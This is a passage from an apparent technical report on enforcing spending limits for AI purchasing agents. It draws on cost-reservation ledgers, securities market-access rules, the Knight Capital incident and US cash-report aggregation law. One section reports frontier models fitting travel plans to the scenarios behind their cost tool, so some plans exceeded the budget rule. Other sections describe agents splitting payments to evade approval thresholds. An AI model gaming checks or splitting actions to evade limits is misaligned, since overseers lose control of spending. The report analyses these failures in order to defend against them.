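A ledger that reserves money keeps its limit only if no purchase costs more than its reservation. If rᵢ is the amount reserved for purchase i and cᵢ is its actual cost, the guarantee has two parts:

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ B.

The ledger keeps total reservations within the limit, but total spending is guaranteed to stay within the reservations only if each reservation is an upper bound on the cost. Reserving the average cost isn't enough, because five orders that cost $200 each on average will often total more than the $1,000 reserved for them.

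The bound for a fixed-price desk is its price plus delivery. Other purchases have no bound that is both safe and close to the usual cost. A hotel that quotes $180 may charge $240 by the time the agent books. The cost of a model call depends on the length of an answer that doesn't exist yet. A task that may take five attempts at $40 each needs a reservation of $200, even if the first attempt usually succeeds. Retries by a model can cost more each time, because a longer context from earlier steps enlarges the input to every later call (*TokenCast*, 2026). If each attempt adds the same amount of text, ten attempts send 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times that amount instead of 10 times.

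The company can sometimes set a maximum cost itself. It can book the hotel room "at no more than $200", so the booking fails if the price has risen above that, and it can cap the number of retries. In both cases, it risks leaving work unfinished to avoid overspending.

### How much agents' costs vary

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Token use on the same problem differed by a factor of up to 30, though the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The most expensive problems also varied most from run to run. When the researchers asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model underestimated. Reservations based on those predictions would have been too small. Experts'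 time estimates were also weak predictors of token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Better instructions can reduce the cost without making it more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7% but did not change its variance. It also reports that the distribution of costs took little compute to predict, though the cost of a single run did not. *TokenCast* forecasts token use before and during a run, with an average error 14.5% lower than that of the best competing method. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but even a good forecast can be too low half the time, which is too often for a reservation.

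A later call can cost more than any seen so far, so the largest observed cost is not a safe bound. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses models for a team of agents within a budget, and takes the longest output in 50 sample tasks as its upper bound on output length. If later outputs come from the same distribution, the next one has about a 2% chance (1/51) of exceeding that maximum. Over 100 calls, the chance that at least one exceeds it is two-thirds (100/150). The total may still fit the budget, because most calls use less than the maximum, but that isn't guaranteed.

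### Estimating the worst case of a model call

When Khan's Token Budgets library reserves money for a model call, it assumes that the output will use the maximum number of tokens the request allows. For the input, it counts one token per byte in the request, since a token normally covers at least one byte. Providers can add text, such as expanded tool descriptions, so the library doubles its input estimate for Anthropic's models. The worst undercount that Khan observed without this margin was a factor of 1.88, which doubling only narrowly covers.

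Khan compared three ways of estimating:

| Estimator | Reservation divided by actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a safety margin (default) | 6.20 on average, 2.51 at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive byte count | 2.11 at the median | Negligible |
| Count from the tokenizer | About 1.0–1.1 | 0.9–1.7 seconds |

The default's average reservation is far above its median because some calls reserve many times what they use. A business that prepays for 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would have to set aside about $3,000 for $500 of use. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives the tightest estimate, but that estimate can become wrong without warning if the provider changes the tokenizer.

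A correct ledger doesn't prevent overspending if the cost estimates are too low. Khan also simulated the same reservation method in Python with a coarser estimator, and it overspent on two providers because it reserved too little.

Settlement can fail when a provider underreports usage, because the ledger returns the unused part of a reservation based on the charge the provider reports. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their limit, by 13.9% on average. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded its limit, by about 138% on average. Checking the ledger against actual bills every three calls reduced that average to 22.9%. Never returning unused money would avoid the problem, but every overestimate would then permanently use up budget.

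### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models now generate reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it as output even though the user sees little or none of it. Khan reports that this hidden reasoning can be 5–50 times as long as the visible answer and argues that the cost can exceed the amount reserved, because the output cap doesn't cover the reasoning. On such workloads, reservations that allowed for the reasoning were 12–40 times the actual cost.

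Two documentation pages, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, contradict part of this argument. Both describe the output cap as a hard limit on everything a request generates, including reasoning. A program that sets the cap and reserves money for all of it therefore has an upper bound on the cost of one request, though a very loose one. OpenAI says reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and suggests leaving at least 25,000 for reasoning and output at first. With a smaller cap, the model may use up its tokens before it starts to answer, and the customer then pays for an empty response.

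Some of the other controls can't guarantee a limit. Anthropic calls its effort setting soft guidance. Khan recommends an older setting, the thinking budget, as a main control, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target rather than a strict cap.

The output cap also applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total output of an agent that makes hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that covers a whole task, but the countdown is only advice to the model. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes enforced session limits. Anthropic's platform adds up the token cost of every thread in a session and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. This limit covers all the threads together, but it applies only to what one provider charges for one session.

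### How over-reservation keeps agents waiting

Suppose each of the five purchasing agents has to run a large product search that will cost $150 in model calls. The total is $750, so all five could work at once within the $1,000 limit. But if the ledger reserves f times the actual cost of each search, at most 1,000 / (150f) agents, rounded down, can start together.

| Reservation divided by actual cost | Reserved per agent | Agents working at once | Agents that eventually finish |
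|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $165 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.11 | $316.50 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.51 | $376.50 | 2 | 5 |
| 6.20 | $930 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle two rows, over-reservation only causes delay. Agents that finish free enough money for the rest to start, though the next agent sometimes has to wait for two others to finish. In the last row, the first agent's search settles at $150 and leaves $850, which is less than the $930 the next agent needs, so no other agent can ever start. If an outcome is unknown, the ledger has to quarantine the full reservation, so a loose estimate also locks up more money after a failure. Securities firms have a similar problem with orders that may never execute, and the next section covers how they may discount these orders.

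Waiting one or two seconds for a tighter estimate hardly matters when an agent is shopping for desks, but it can matter a lot when an agent makes thousands of short calls.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, uses the same reserve-and-settle method for its token quotas. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output tokens when a request starts, and returns unused tokens at the end. AWS warns that if a customer doesn't set a maximum, the service uses the model's full capacity, for example 64,000 tokens. A few short calls can then exhaust the quota for everyone who shares it.

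AWS's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock* notes that a long answer can also use more than Bedrock's initial reservation, because each output token counts five times toward the quota for some models. For a request to such a model with 1,000 input tokens and a maximum output of 4,000, Bedrock reserves 5,000 tokens of quota. An answer of 3,000 tokens brings the total used to 1,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 16,000.

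### Limits that hold with a given probability

Instead of reserving for every worst case, the company can require that the total will probably fit. This is called a chance constraint. If Xᵢ is the uncertain cost of agent i, the requirement is

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≤ B) ≥ α.

With B = $1,000 and α = 0.9, the probability that the total exceeds the limit must be at most 10%. A $1,000 limit on the expected cost would allow a job that costs $500 or $1,500 with equal probability, even though it would overspend half the time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* describes a similar problem in training, where an agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones if the constraint applies only on average across budgets.

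The 90% bound of a cost is the amount that the cost stays within 90% of the time. For a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, it is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. Suppose each agent's cost has a mean of $160 and a standard deviation of $30. Each 90% bound is then about $198, and the five add up to $992. The 90% bound of the total depends on how closely the costs move together:

| Correlation between each pair of costs | Standard deviation of the total | 90% bound of the total |
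|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $67 | $886 |
| 0.5 | $116 | $949 |
| 1 (perfectly correlated) | $150 | $992 |

When costs are independent, one agent's low cost often offsets another's high one. Adding the separate bounds gives the right answer only if all five costs rise and fall exactly together. Otherwise the company sets aside too much and rejects plans that satisfy the constraint.

Treating correlated costs as independent leads to the opposite error. If the company allows $886 but the correlation is really 0.5, the total has a 23% chance of exceeding that amount instead of 10%. Some correlation is likely, since a busy season or a rise in shipping prices affects several purchases at once.

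However, separate bounds aren't always cautious. Suppose each of five agents has a 92% chance of costing $100 and an 8% chance of costing $700. Each agent's 90% bound is $100, so the bounds add up to $500. But if the costs are independent, at least one agent will cost $700 in 34% of jobs, bringing the total to at least $1,100. The software agents that Bai and colleagues studied also had occasional very expensive runs, so separate bounds may be unsafe for them.

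The company can be safe under any distribution and correlation of costs by dividing the permitted risk among the agents. If each of the five has a 98% chance of staying within its own bound, the chance that any of them exceeds its bound is at most 5 × 2% = 10%. In this example, though, each 98% bound is $700, so the company would need $3,500.

### A travel planner with one budget

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, using a system made up of an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system. The itinerary planner chooses paid attractions and the budget planner chooses flights and hotels, so both draw on the same money. The researchers made 2,728 requests for 88 trips, with budgets from 0.7 to 2 times the smallest amount for which their joint solver could find an acceptable plan.

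Each trip had to have at least a 90% chance of staying within its budget. The cost model gave each price its own distribution and included a shared demand factor that made prices rise and fall together. A separate validation program simulated each plan's cost 100,000 times and rejected the plan if more than 10% of the simulations went over budget. In this study, a plan "over the money limit" is therefore one with too high a risk of going over budget, though the traveler might still stay within it.

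When the components ran one after another, 51% of requests received a plan that broke a shared limit. That figure includes requests whose budget was too small for any acceptable plan. Among requests whose budget allowed an acceptable plan, the share was 20.7%. It fell from 67% at the smallest workable budget to 4.5% at 1.25 times that amount. When budgets were weighted to match those people chose in an earlier user study, the share was 5.2%.

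Dividing the money in advance still left 40.4–52.9% of budgeted requests with a plan that exceeded a limit, depending on the share reserved for attractions.

Dev and colleagues tried other ways to calculate the safety margin. With a separate 90% bound on each cost, there were no overruns, but the system produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when it used one bound on the joint total. When the system treated the costs as independent, the validator rejected 92% of its plans. When it ignored uncertainty and used a single estimate for each price, the validator rejected all its plans.

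#### Checking a plan on fresh scenarios

Even with the joint bound, the validator at first rejected 22% of plans. The system had tested many possible plans on the same 2,000 simulated price scenarios and chosen the best one that fit the budget. Some plans fit only because those scenarios happened to be favorable, and choosing among many candidates made the system more likely to pick such a plan. Among plans whose estimated 90% cost was within 0.5% of the budget, 81% failed validation.

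The remedy was to test the chosen plan on 2,000 new scenarios and pass it only if it went over budget in at most 8.85% of them. The threshold is below 10% to allow for chance in the new sample. A plan that really breaks the 10% rule has at most a 5% chance of passing, provided the system chose it before drawing the scenarios. If a plan failed, the system tried a cheaper one. With this test, the validator rejected none of the released plans, and the system still found a plan for every request that had one.

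Adding a 2% margin to the cost estimate also removed the failures. Raising the required probability to 95% did not, because the system still chose plans just inside the new boundary, and 25% of them failed.

The final system first estimates the 90% bound of the total cost. It plans the itinerary and the bookings together only when the budget is tight, and otherwise lets the components work in turn. This approach required about half as many component proposals as joint planning for every request.

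#### Language models in charge

The researchers also gave the components as tools to three frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, along with the same 90% rule. On 260 requests, 15–30% of the plans the models released exceeded the money limit. The models produced a valid plan for 61–69% of the requests that had one, compared with 72% when the components ran in sequence.

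Most plans that failed on budget failed narrowly, with a median probability of overspending of 10.3%, just above the permitted 10%. The models had adjusted their plans to fit the 2,000 scenarios behind their cost tool, so a verifier that used the same scenarios made little difference. Testing on new scenarios removed the overruns, but left valid plans for only 32–41% of the requests that had one. The test rejected many plans that the validator accepted, because they were too close to the limit. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, since the researchers applied this test afterwards and gave them no chance to revise a rejected plan.

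#### When the cost model is wrong

New scenarios don't help if they come from a faulty cost model. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more widely than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the system's released plans met the 90% rule. When prices moved together more strongly than expected, 18% met it. Solving every request jointly was no more robust.

Nearly every plan fails the rule because the system uses almost all the risk it is allowed, so a moderate error in the model is enough to exceed that allowance. This doesn't mean that 99.3% of travelers would overspend. For a normally distributed total with exactly a 10% chance of exceeding the budget, a 25% wider spread raises that chance to about 15%.

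The study used synthetic price distributions and had no actual travel costs to compare with its predictions. It is strong evidence about the errors that come from adding, sampling and selecting, but it can't show how accurately a model would predict the cost of real trips.

### What each kind of limit promises

A hard limit holds for every job without relying on a forecast, as long as every payment goes through the ledger and no charge exceeds its reservation. But it doesn't guarantee that the agents can finish, because the money may run out before an essential purchase.

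A chance constraint covers the whole job before the first payment, so it can ensure that the complete plan will probably stay within budget. The estimated probability is only as accurate as the cost model. The constraint also doesn't limit the size of an overrun, and the risk of at least one overrun grows over repeated jobs. If ten independent jobs each have a 90% chance of staying within budget, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

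The company can use a chance constraint to choose the plan, use a ledger to approve each payment, and set a maximum price on every order. If costs turn out higher than expected, the ledger blocks the last purchases and the total stays within $1,000. The agents should therefore start with the purchases the office needs most.

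## Exposure limits in securities trading

Stockbrokers had to solve a version of the office's problem long before anyone ran purchasing agents. A broker lets many automated programs send orders at the same time, doesn't know which orders will become trades, and is responsible for those that do. The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain now requires brokers to check automated orders against limits before the orders reach a market.

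### How one order becomes many

A stock usually trades on several exchanges and on alternative trading systems, which also match buyers with sellers. Any one of these may have too few sellers to fill a customer's large buy order, so the broker's router, a program that decides where to send orders, can split it into smaller ones. Traders call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders.

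Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, and the router sends child orders for 400, 300 and 300 to three exchanges. The first two sell the full amount, but the third has only 100 shares available. The router cancels the remaining 200 and tries to buy them elsewhere. To avoid buying too many, it has to keep

shares bought + shares in open child orders ≤ size of the parent order.

This is the exposure rule applied to shares instead of dollars. The router must also wait for the third exchange to confirm the cancellation before it sends a new order for 200 shares, or the customer could end up with 1,200.

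Some brokerage customers run their own trading programs. With direct market access, their orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while with sponsored access they go straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), reported that some brokers applied no checks to sponsored orders and could be unaware that the orders had been placed, although the brokers were legally responsible for every trade.

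The SEC calculated that a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. As with a lagging meter, the total is the rate multiplied by the delay, here $6 million a second for 120 seconds.

### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that exceed pre-set thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". A customer's threshold limits the broker's exposure from that customer's trading, and the broker's own threshold limits trading on its own account. The broker chooses the amounts but must be able to justify them.

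The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. In the SEC's example, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on total value would allow or reject both, and catching the error takes a separate check on the price.

The checks must be automatic and happen before an order reaches the market. Some brokers asked whether they could let an order through and cancel it immediately if it exceeded a limit. SEC staff answered no in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), because the order might execute before the cancellation arrived. A refund doesn't keep the office within its limit for a similar reason.

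The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It may use software from another company if that company is independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may change the limits. The SEC said that a customer who controlled the limits would be policing itself. The broker can assign some compliance checks to another broker that knows the customer better, but it cannot assign the financial limits.

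According to the SEC staff, only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count toward a customer's aggregate threshold. A customer with a $5 million threshold can trade futures or swaps without using any of it, although the broker should consider that activity when it chooses the amount. Each broker counts only the orders that go through it, so a fund that uses three brokers can have three separate limits. The rule protects brokers and markets from a customer's trading, so a fund that wants to limit its total exposure has to add up the three accounts itself.

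### Counting orders before they execute

When the SEC proposed the rule, one commenter suggested counting only executed orders toward the limit. Once those orders exceeded the limit, the broker would block new orders and cancel open ones. The SEC rejected this suggestion because automated programs can build up exposure very quickly.

If brokers counted only executed trades against the limit, any number of orders could pass the check before the first one executed, as in the race between the five purchasing agents. Brokers therefore have to count each order when they send it.

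Counting every order in full can greatly overstate the risk, however. Market makers continually offer to buy and sell at stated prices, and they replace these offers as prices move. The rule treats the offers as orders, but few of them may execute. The SEC therefore allows a broker to discount open orders, where appropriate, if a reasonable model supports the discount. In the notation used earlier, with S for the value of executed orders and mₖ for the full value of open order k, exposure becomes

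E = S + Σ pₖmₖ,

where pₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely order k is to execute.

For example, a customer might have $200,000 in executed orders and $4,000,000 in open orders. The model predicts that 5% of the open orders will execute. With the discount, exposure is $200,000 + 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $400,000, well within a $1,000,000 limit. Without the discount, exposure would be $4,200,000, and the broker would have to block most of these orders.

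With the discount, whether the limit holds depends on a forecast of how many orders will execute. An average of 5% is a poor guide to the worst day, because orders don't execute independently. If prices fall sharply, nearly every open buy order may execute within seconds, just as the shares are losing value. Exposure would then jump from $400,000 to $4,200,000 without the customer sending any new orders. The SEC expects brokers to keep checking the accuracy of their models and adjust them, but the adopting release doesn't specify how likely the limit must be to hold. A second cap on the undiscounted value of open orders would at least bound the error.

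The office could face the same choice if the furniture agent bid $300 in each of five auctions for used desks, expecting to win one. Reserving the full amount of every bid would take $1,500, so the ledger would allow only three bids. If the ledger reserved only $60 for each bid, all five would take $300, but the company would owe $1,500 if the agent won every auction. The agent could avoid this by bidding in one auction at a time, or only where it can withdraw a bid.

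The SEC also suggests an early warning when a customer approaches the threshold, so that the broker can act before the block takes effect.

### One million dollars at five markets

Some brokers wanted to set a separate limit for each exchange. The SEC allowed this if the separate limits add up to the aggregate limit. In its example, a customer with a limit of $1,000,000 has access to five markets, and the broker sets a limit of $200,000 at each.

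This is the division into fixed escrow shares described earlier, and it has the same drawback. If the customer uses $200,000 at the first market and nothing elsewhere, the first market's control rejects the next order even though $800,000 is unused. The SEC says the broker can't raise the first limit to reflect the unused part of the others. Each market's control has to work as if the customer had already reached the limit at every other market.

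The customer can still use the other limits later, so raising the first one to $1,000,000 would allow a total of $1,800,000. The SEC's example does not discuss transfers in which another market's limit is lowered first.

A single control for all five markets would keep money from sitting unused in one market when it is needed in another. But every order would have to pass through that control first, which would add delay, and traders use sponsored access partly to reduce delay. According to the SEC staff, brokers that use several separate control systems have to coordinate them.

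### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its router sent millions of unwanted orders. An internal review had already concluded that the firm complied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's account.

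In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

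Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. On August 1, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many had already executed. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

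The router obtained more than 4 million executions from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second and almost 19,000 for each parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would lose money if their prices rose. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

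The missing count explains how the orders started. Several other controls could have stopped them:

| Part of the system | What happened | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Router | It ignored completed trades when sending more child orders | Completed trades plus open orders must stay within the parent order |
| Link from order records to router | The news that parent orders were complete didn't arrive | Results must reach the program that approves the next action |
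| Exit from the router | No control compared outgoing orders with incoming ones | The monitor must come after the last program that can create orders |
| Limits on trading groups | They left out open orders | Exposure must include commitments |
| Account for unmatched trades | It had a $2 million limit but no link to an automatic block | A hard limit must be able to stop the next action |
| Whole firm | It had no total threshold linked to automatic controls | One total must cover every part of the firm |
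| Risk monitor | It checked positions after execution, fell behind in heavy trading and relied on people watching it | The check must come before the action and use a current total |

Knight's 33 Account temporarily held trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of a parent order. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up there, but they couldn't quickly tell where it had come from because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitor also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching it had to know them by heart.

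A rough calculation suggests that the exact threshold mattered much less than whether crossing it stopped the orders. Knight's final positions, counting purchases and short sales together, came to $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily over 45 minutes, the increase was about $2.5 million a second, so the 33 Account could have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. At that rate, even a block set at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

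Knight's $2 million limit applied to its gross position, the sum of its purchases and short sales. A net limit would have applied to the difference between them, which was only $350 million, less than the firm eventually lost. The purchases and short sales were in different stocks, so gains on one side would not necessarily offset losses on the other.

Knight also missed a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting around 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

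Knight's technicians made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it while the router was still connected to the market, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. For a company running agents, this is an argument for stopping payments before looking for the cause.

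Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices. The firm fixed that system, but the SEC criticized it for not checking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any source.

### European rules and later findings

Britain has its own version of RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading. Article 15 of the British text, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires firms to include every order in the calculation of their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. These limits cover prices, order values, order sizes and numbers of messages. The article separately requires firms to block or cancel orders that might compromise their overall risk thresholds. Where appropriate, firms must also control exposure by client, trader, trading desk or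 the firm as a whole.

Article 15 also requires a throttle on repeated execution. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system must switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The throttle applies whatever the reason for the repetition, so it could have helped against a fault like Knight's.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, added detail in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing followed a review of firms' controls, which ESMA and national regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and weren't always robust.

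ESMA says that firms should apply their limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. They should also compare the cumulative total of the child orders with the amount originally set for the parent, which Knight's router did not do. ESMA's stated purpose is to catch loops in the program that sends the orders.

The briefing also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader can override a soft block after receiving a warning, but can't override a hard block alone, and any change to a hard block's settings should involve the risk and compliance staff. However, Article 15 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade, and the risk function must verify it and a designated person must approve it.

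Some brokers still fail to account for the total across their separate controls. FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, publishes an annual report on the faults it finds. In the 2026 edition, *Market Access Rule* lists firms that relied too heavily on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together. Some didn't assess whether one customer was sending too many messages across different connections and markets. As with the separate rate limiters described earlier, the customer's total can then be several times what any one control allows.

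FINRA doesn't report how many firms had this fault, so it's unclear how common it is. But the fault persists even though a rule has required aggregate thresholds for well over a decade. FINRA also found firms whose procedures didn't ensure that temporarily raised limits returned to their original amounts. An agent's budget has the same weakness if somebody raises it for an urgent purchase and forgets to lower it again.

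### AI in trading

Firms have begun to use AI upstream of these controls. ESMA describes some that use reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It notes that neither the main EU trading law nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it expects firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design their controls. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change in a model's behavior that nobody has tested.

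A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, and it must be able to suspend the software without the supplier's consent.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described what FINRA had learned from brokers about AI agents. Firms were beginning to explore several types, including agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades. The risks Ruppert lists include that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their multi-step decisions can be hard to trace. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

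An exposure limit handles the second of these risks fairly well. The control can reject an order using only the order's value and the current total, regardless of why the agent chose it. It can't detect whether an agent is buying the wrong shares within its limit.

### What carries over to purchasing agents

The office's ledger already includes much of the trading design, since it counts orders on approval and keeps the limit out of the agents' control. The rule about parent and child orders adds a check that purchases match the approved task, which a single $1,000 limit doesn't provide. Suppose the company approves one desk for up to $300, and a fault makes the furniture agent order it repeatedly. With only the $1,000 limit, the ledger would allow three desks, because they total at most $900. With the added check, it would reject the second desk. Where agents create helpers, this check has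 to come after the last helper that can place an order, just as Knight needed a check at the exit from its router.

Three features of securities markets make these controls much easier to build, and purchasing agents can't count on any of them.

Exchange orders follow a standard form that states the security, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price, so a program can calculate their value in microseconds. A purchasing agent, however, may commit the company by clicking a button, starting a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription, or writing "that works for us" in an email. A monitor has to recognize these as commitments before it can add them up. SEC staff allow for a similar difficulty under the market access rule. They accept a manual check if a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand, but they require an automated check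 if any step before execution is electronic. The company could likewise have a person approve any purchase that doesn't go through its payment gateway.

Many orders also have a known maximum cost. An order to buy 300 shares at no more than $20 can't cost more than $6,000 plus fees, and the buyer can't lose more than that. Short positions are an exception, because the seller can lose more than the original sale brought in if the price keeps rising. Purchasing agents often have no such maximum unless the company imposes one.

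Exchanges accept orders only from their members, and alternative trading systems only from their subscribers. A customer's order therefore has to carry the identifier of a broker that is legally responsible for it, which gives regulators close to complete mediation for orders on those markets. No comparable intermediary stands between an AI agent and all the sellers on the internet, so the company has to create one itself.

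Robinhood (2026), a US broker, is an example of a gatekeeper that controls part of the path. In May 2026, it began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. An agent can use only the money that the customer deposits there, so the account is an escrow share. At first, agents can trade only stocks. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change. Customers can also choose to approve each purchase.

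These limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents, and that the customer bears the risk of their orders. The account and the card have separate limits, so a customer who wants one total for both has to divide it between them in advance.

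## Splitting an action to stay under a limit

Splitting an order has no effect on a cap that applies to a true sum. If an order of x dollars becomes m smaller orders, then

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = x,

so a ledger that adds up every payment reaches the same total either way, and $600 counts the same as six times $100. If the ledger has $500 left, it will refuse the single order but approve five of the six small ones. The limit still holds, although the company may have paid for five-sixths of a table.

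Splitting an action gets around a limit only when the control doesn't add up everything one principal does. The control may check each item separately, count by agent instead of by company, reset every week, or leave out some payments. These are design faults, and most are simple to fix.

### What the sum leaves out

In the earlier example, three $300 payments for a $900 conference table avoided the approval the company required above $400. One fix is to pair the threshold with a cap on the total. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for authorizing transactions, a procurement agent may pay up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month, and the system reserves the amount before each payment. This limits monthly spending but doesn't restore the approval requirement, because the agent could still buy one $25,000 service in five payments.

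To restore the human check, the company has to apply the threshold to the whole purchase instead of to each payment. Each payment record then needs an identifier for its purchase, and the gateway requests human approval as soon as the payments under one identifier exceed $400. If a purchase is split into three instalments of $300, the gateway requests approval at the second, after the first has been paid. A ledger that counts exposure triggers the request at the first instalment, because accepting a $900 quote commits the company to $900 whatever the payment schedule. The gateway should derive the identifier from the task, the seller and the quote, because agents that chose their own identifiers could use a new one for every payment.

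A purchase identifier also helps with limits that reset. If a $1,000 weekly limit resets on Monday, agents can pay $900 toward an $1,800 order on Sunday and the other $900 the next day. A sliding window would refuse the second payment on Monday but allow it a week later. If the ledger keeps a total for each purchase until the purchase is complete, it can refuse the second payment no matter how long the agents wait.

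Setting a separate limit for each category can allow more spending than the company intended. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so that an agent can have one allowance for daily operations and another for emergencies. But if each policy counts only the payments it approved, two policies of $600 allow $1,200. The agent can't add a third policy without a person's approval, because AESP requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions. In the gateway that *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes, each spending rule covers either a single AI model or a tag. A rule for one model doesn't count calls to other models, while a rule for a tag can cover a whole family of models. In both systems, the company can prevent the extra spending by checking each payment against both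 its category's limit and a limit on the total across all categories.

Rounding can make small payments disappear from the sum. If a model call costs $0.004 and the ledger rounds each call to the nearest cent, 10,000 calls cost $40 but appear as $0. Rounding n payments to the nearest unit u can hide up to nu/2 of spending. Rounding every payment up prevents undercounting, but the ledger would then show $100 for those calls. A better ledger stores amounts in the smallest unit that any provider charges and rounds only for display.

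### Cash reports in US law

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. This threshold is more like the office's approval rule than its spending limit, because large deposits are legal and the purpose is to make sure somebody learns of them.

*Aggregation*, a US federal regulation in the online eCFR, sets out how banks must add up cash transactions. A bank has to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its domestic branches count as one bank. Cash in and cash out have separate totals, so a withdrawal doesn't cancel a deposit. Night and weekend deposits count toward the next business day.

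The bank adds up each person's transactions across accounts. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report the total of $11,000.

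FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if the facts contradict it, for example if the companies share staff and an address, or if one company repeatedly pays another's expenses from its account. From then on, the bank adds their deposits together.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires a business that receives cash in instalments to combine payments for one transaction or for several related ones. This is the legal equivalent of a purchase identifier. Under the same code's *Aggregation* section, a casino is treated as knowing what its employees learn from its own books and logs.

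Even so, a bank can't add up deposits at other banks, and its own total resets every business day. Congress addressed these gaps in 1986 with a criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions*, structuring can involve any amount and can span multiple institutions and days.

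### Intent and honest division

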